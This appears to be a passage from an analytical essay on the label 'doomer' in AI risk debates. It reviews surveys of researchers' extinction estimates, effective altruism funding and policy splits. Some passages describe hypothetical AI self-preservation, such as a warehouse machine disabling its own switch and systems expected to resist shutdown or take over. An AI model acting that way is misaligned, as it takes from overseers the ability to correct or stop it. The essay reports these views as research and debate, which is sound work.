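The EA Survey's ranking of causes is weak evidence of how high ordinary members put the risk, because someone with a p(doom) of 5% could easily rank AI first. Two of the movement's founders give estimates well below the summit's median. Ord puts the risk at 10%, and MacAskill has put it between 1% and 10%.

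### What AI researchers believe

Several recent surveys of AI experts measure something other than p(doom). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a late-2025 study of 272 experts, who judged that if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An expert who feared a very expensive cyberattack could give such an estimate and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

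*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, carried out in the summer of 2024. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts their answers with the warnings of "doomers" and concludes that most researchers don't share the doomers' fear. However, the researchers were asked "What worries you most about AI?", so one who saw a 5% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of mass unemployment might well have answered "unemployment".

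The best figures are older and come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people, or 15%, responded. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction.

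The broadest version of the question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and 47% of them put the risk at 10% or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes the same answers and reports that they ranged from zero to 70%, even without the highest and lowest 5%.

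Another 661 people estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice as high. One cause of extinction can't be more likely than all the causes together, so the answers are evidently rough. But this version of the question settles an earlier dispute over Tristan Harris's claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% risk. His claim rested on the answers of only 162 people in 2022. A year later, four times as many people answered the same question, and 51% gave at least 10%.

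People with a good record of forecasting are much less worried. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which 88 "superforecasters" gave a median estimate of 0.38% for AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. These figures are lower partly because they leave out disempowerment. Grace and colleagues also cite evidence that a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In one experiment, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

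### Whether worried people answered the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a well-known AI researcher, declined to take the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had paid for the survey. If many others declined for the same reason, the results would make AI researchers look more worried than they are.

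Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who began answering reached the end. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who had no obvious reason to use the survey to campaign. She also points out that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%. These are good answers, although she has an interest in defending her own survey.

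Some doubt remains because 85% of the people invited didn't take part. If all of them put the risk below 10%, the share who put it at 10% or higher would fall from 47% of respondents to about 7% of everyone invited, which is still more than a thousand researchers. The true share is probably much closer to 47%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from people who really did select themselves, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer to almost the same question, asked before the event began, was 50.5%.

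### Why the mean is three times the median

Suppose ten researchers give these estimates:

0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 50%, 70%

The median is the middle of the list, 5%. The mean is 161 divided by ten, or about 16%. The last two people contribute 120 of the 161 points. If the most worried person answered 10% instead of 70%, the mean would drop to about 10% and the median would stay at 5%. A few very high estimates pull the mean up because nobody can answer below zero to balance them.

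The median, 5%, is the right figure for the typical AI researcher's opinion, and an activist who quotes the mean as the typical view exaggerates how worried researchers are. But someone who had to act on the ten estimates, with no idea which researcher to trust, should use the mean. If each researcher is equally likely to be right, the overall chance of catastrophe is 16%, and a sceptic who plans around the median ignores the people who may be right about the worst case.

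A single figure hides the disagreement among experts. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. A person who asks a chatbot for the experts' view could easily conclude, wrongly, that the experts agree.

### How many people each meaning covers

In its mildest sense, "doomer" means someone who thinks catastrophe is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice. The share of AI researchers who fit depends on the sacrifice. In the 2023 survey, 58% saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. But when Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 35% chose a slower one. The mild sense covers between about a third and 70% of researchers, and practically everyone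 at the summit, where the lowest estimate was 5%.

Far fewer people think catastrophe is probable. About one in 20 of the AI researchers who answered the broadest question put the probability at 70% or more. The share who put it at 50% or more must be higher, but it can't exceed about a third, because the mean answer was 16.2%. At the summit, about a quarter of the 59 people who shared their answers gave 50% or more, and nine gave at least 70%, so even among leaders of the field, most don't expect the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

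The surveys contain hardly any sign of people who think catastrophe is inevitable and resistance pointless. Nobody at the summit put the chance of catastrophe above 95%, but people who thought resistance pointless would have had little reason to attend.

"Doomer" works poorly as an insult. If it covers half the profession, it doesn't identify a fringe, and if it means fatalists, it applies to almost no one in these surveys. It fits best as a name for people who think catastrophe is more likely than not, such as Yudkowsky. Some of them are influential, but they are a minority even among people who work on AI risk.

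### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 of them (about 10%) responded. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements, rather than give a probability, and he had drawn those statements from interviews with AI researchers.

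Field found that the answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" were more likely to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that others had overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The two patterns resemble Karnofsky's old distinction between tools and agents. They were also linked to whether and when people wanted AGI. Those who would never build it mostly rejected the idea that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, while those who wanted AGI soon were more likely to agree with it.

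Many of the experts had never encountered the standard arguments. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. The warehouse machine that disables its own switch is an example. People who knew such terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

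Field's suggestion that some sceptics don't know the arguments may be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. Knowledge of instrumental convergence also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. When Field gave his participants a short passage to read, which in most cases argued for concern, their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a mild test, but one would expect it to have some effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

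His figures for safety researchers also come from ten people at most, largely from the fellowship that paid for the study. The larger groups are more informative, and they don't divide neatly into two camps. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a researcher who puts the risk at 3% can think Yudkowsky is badly wrong and still want colleagues to take precautions.

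### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026, so AI's share of effective altruism's money has grown very quickly. That spending makes it hard to defend, without qualification, either the critics' claim that the movement abandoned the poor or the defenders' reply that most of it has nothing to do with AI.

But the movement still supports poor people. GiveWell still directs money to bed nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and vaccination, and the $1.4 billion that Singer cites went to charities of this kind. Olvera adds work that seldom makes the news. Effective altruists paid for the final trial of a malaria vaccine, supported bans on the pesticides most often used for suicide in poor farming countries, and are helping to get lead out of paint and turmeric. They were also the first large funders of the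 American campaign to build more housing.

A fairer criticism is that the money for AI could have done more good elsewhere. At about $4,100 a life, $1 billion would save about 240,000 people, though charities would probably run out of opportunities that cheap before they had spent it all. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is negligible will find this appalling, but their objection is to the movement's priorities. To show that the movement abandoned anyone, they would have to show that its spending on global health had fallen.

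Defenders are right that most of the movement is not about AI if they are counting projects or people, but their claim is weaker if they are counting dollars. For AI to make up less than half of the movement's spending in 2026, all other causes together would have to receive more than $1 billion, even without counting what other donors give to AI safety. Singer's figure of $1.4 billion doesn't settle this, because it is a total over many years. It is safer to say that much of the movement has nothing to do with AI.

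People who receive AI safety funding don't necessarily expect doom, either. According to Olvera, much of what Coefficient Giving funds in this area is narrow technical research.

### What the people called doomers do

Most of the people critics call doomers have jobs trying to prevent human extinction, whereas a fatalist might prepare for it or try to enjoy the time left. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 2,874 papers purely about AI safety at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They identified the papers partly by keywords, so some of the researchers may never have worried about extinction, but that is still a lot of work on a problem that doomers supposedly consider hopeless. Others work on policy. In 2023 Olvera was tracking which countries had rules for AI, and people she knows try to stop companies from evading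 chip export controls.

When the organisers of the 2026 summit asked which kinds of work most needed more money, attendees put advocacy and policy at the top and technical safety research tenth out of 14. Of the 59, 43 thought that work on the danger of a person or government using AI to seize power deserved more resources. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger that AI itself would take over, which doesn't fit the image of people obsessed with rebellious machines.

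Some of the most pessimistic people work or have worked at the companies building AI. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman lists estimates that researchers gave after Coxon resigned. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

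A researcher might put the risk at 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and think a slowdown is as likely as not. Her overall estimate would be 40%, which sounds very gloomy. But she would also believe that a successful campaign for a slowdown would remove most of the danger, so she would have more reason to act than someone who puts the risk at 5% whatever anybody does.

### Building carefully or stopping

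"Doomer" can cover people who agree on the size of the risk but want opposite things. Suppose two engineers both put the risk of extinction from AI at 30%. One joins Anthropic because she expects somebody to build superintelligence anyway and thinks a careful company at the front could bring the risk down to 25%. The other campaigns for a halt because he thinks another strong competitor makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 35%. Each believes the other is making extinction more likely.

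*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the second engineer's side, arguing that stopping the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Anthropic's leaders asked for a joint slowdown in September 2026 but kept building. In November, more than 1,000 people signed the statement calling the company unsafe. A law that satisfied one side could outrage the other. For example, a strict licensing system might let careful companies carry on, which supporters of a halt want to prevent.

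The disagreement isn't only between these two groups. Field found that most of the few safety researchers in his sample wanted to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", so they favoured neither a permanent ban nor a race. Among AI researchers generally, 39% told Grace and colleagues that faster progress would make them more optimistic, slightly more than the 35% who preferred slower progress. Since 58% of researchers saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, more than a fifth must have seen that much danger without preferring slower progress. A person's p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to how they would vote on AI policy.

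### The case for keeping the word

The best defence of "doomer" is that it refers to a real group. Field found that beliefs about AI cluster. People who expect machines to resist control also tend to think the risk is serious and to want AGI to arrive later. Many of them know one another, read the same websites and depend on the same few donors. Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as bias. A journalist or senator who wants to discuss this network needs a short name for it.

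The alternatives are also poor, as the LessWrong dispute showed. "AI safety" covers too many subjects to pick out the people who fear extinction, and none of the proposed replacements has caught on.

This is a good argument for having a name, but a weaker one for "doomer". The clusters are loose and lack the boundary the word suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by subject, so their map separates safety from ethics but doesn't show who expects to die. Even on that map, 51% of authors with at least two papers had written about both subjects. About half of Field's sample expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, so his "agent" cluster isn't a small sect.

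A vague word like "doomer" does more damage in politics than in conversation, where a listener can ask what the speaker means. People use it to dismiss a political proposal without discussing it. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could have supported SB 1047, for example, and calling the bill's supporters doomers added nothing to the serious objections to it.

"Doomer" is least misleading when it refers to people who think AI will probably kill everyone, and a speaker who uses it that way can easily say so. For others who are called doomers, naming the policy they support is usually clearer. "Supporters of a halt" is only a little longer, and most of the people it describes would accept it.
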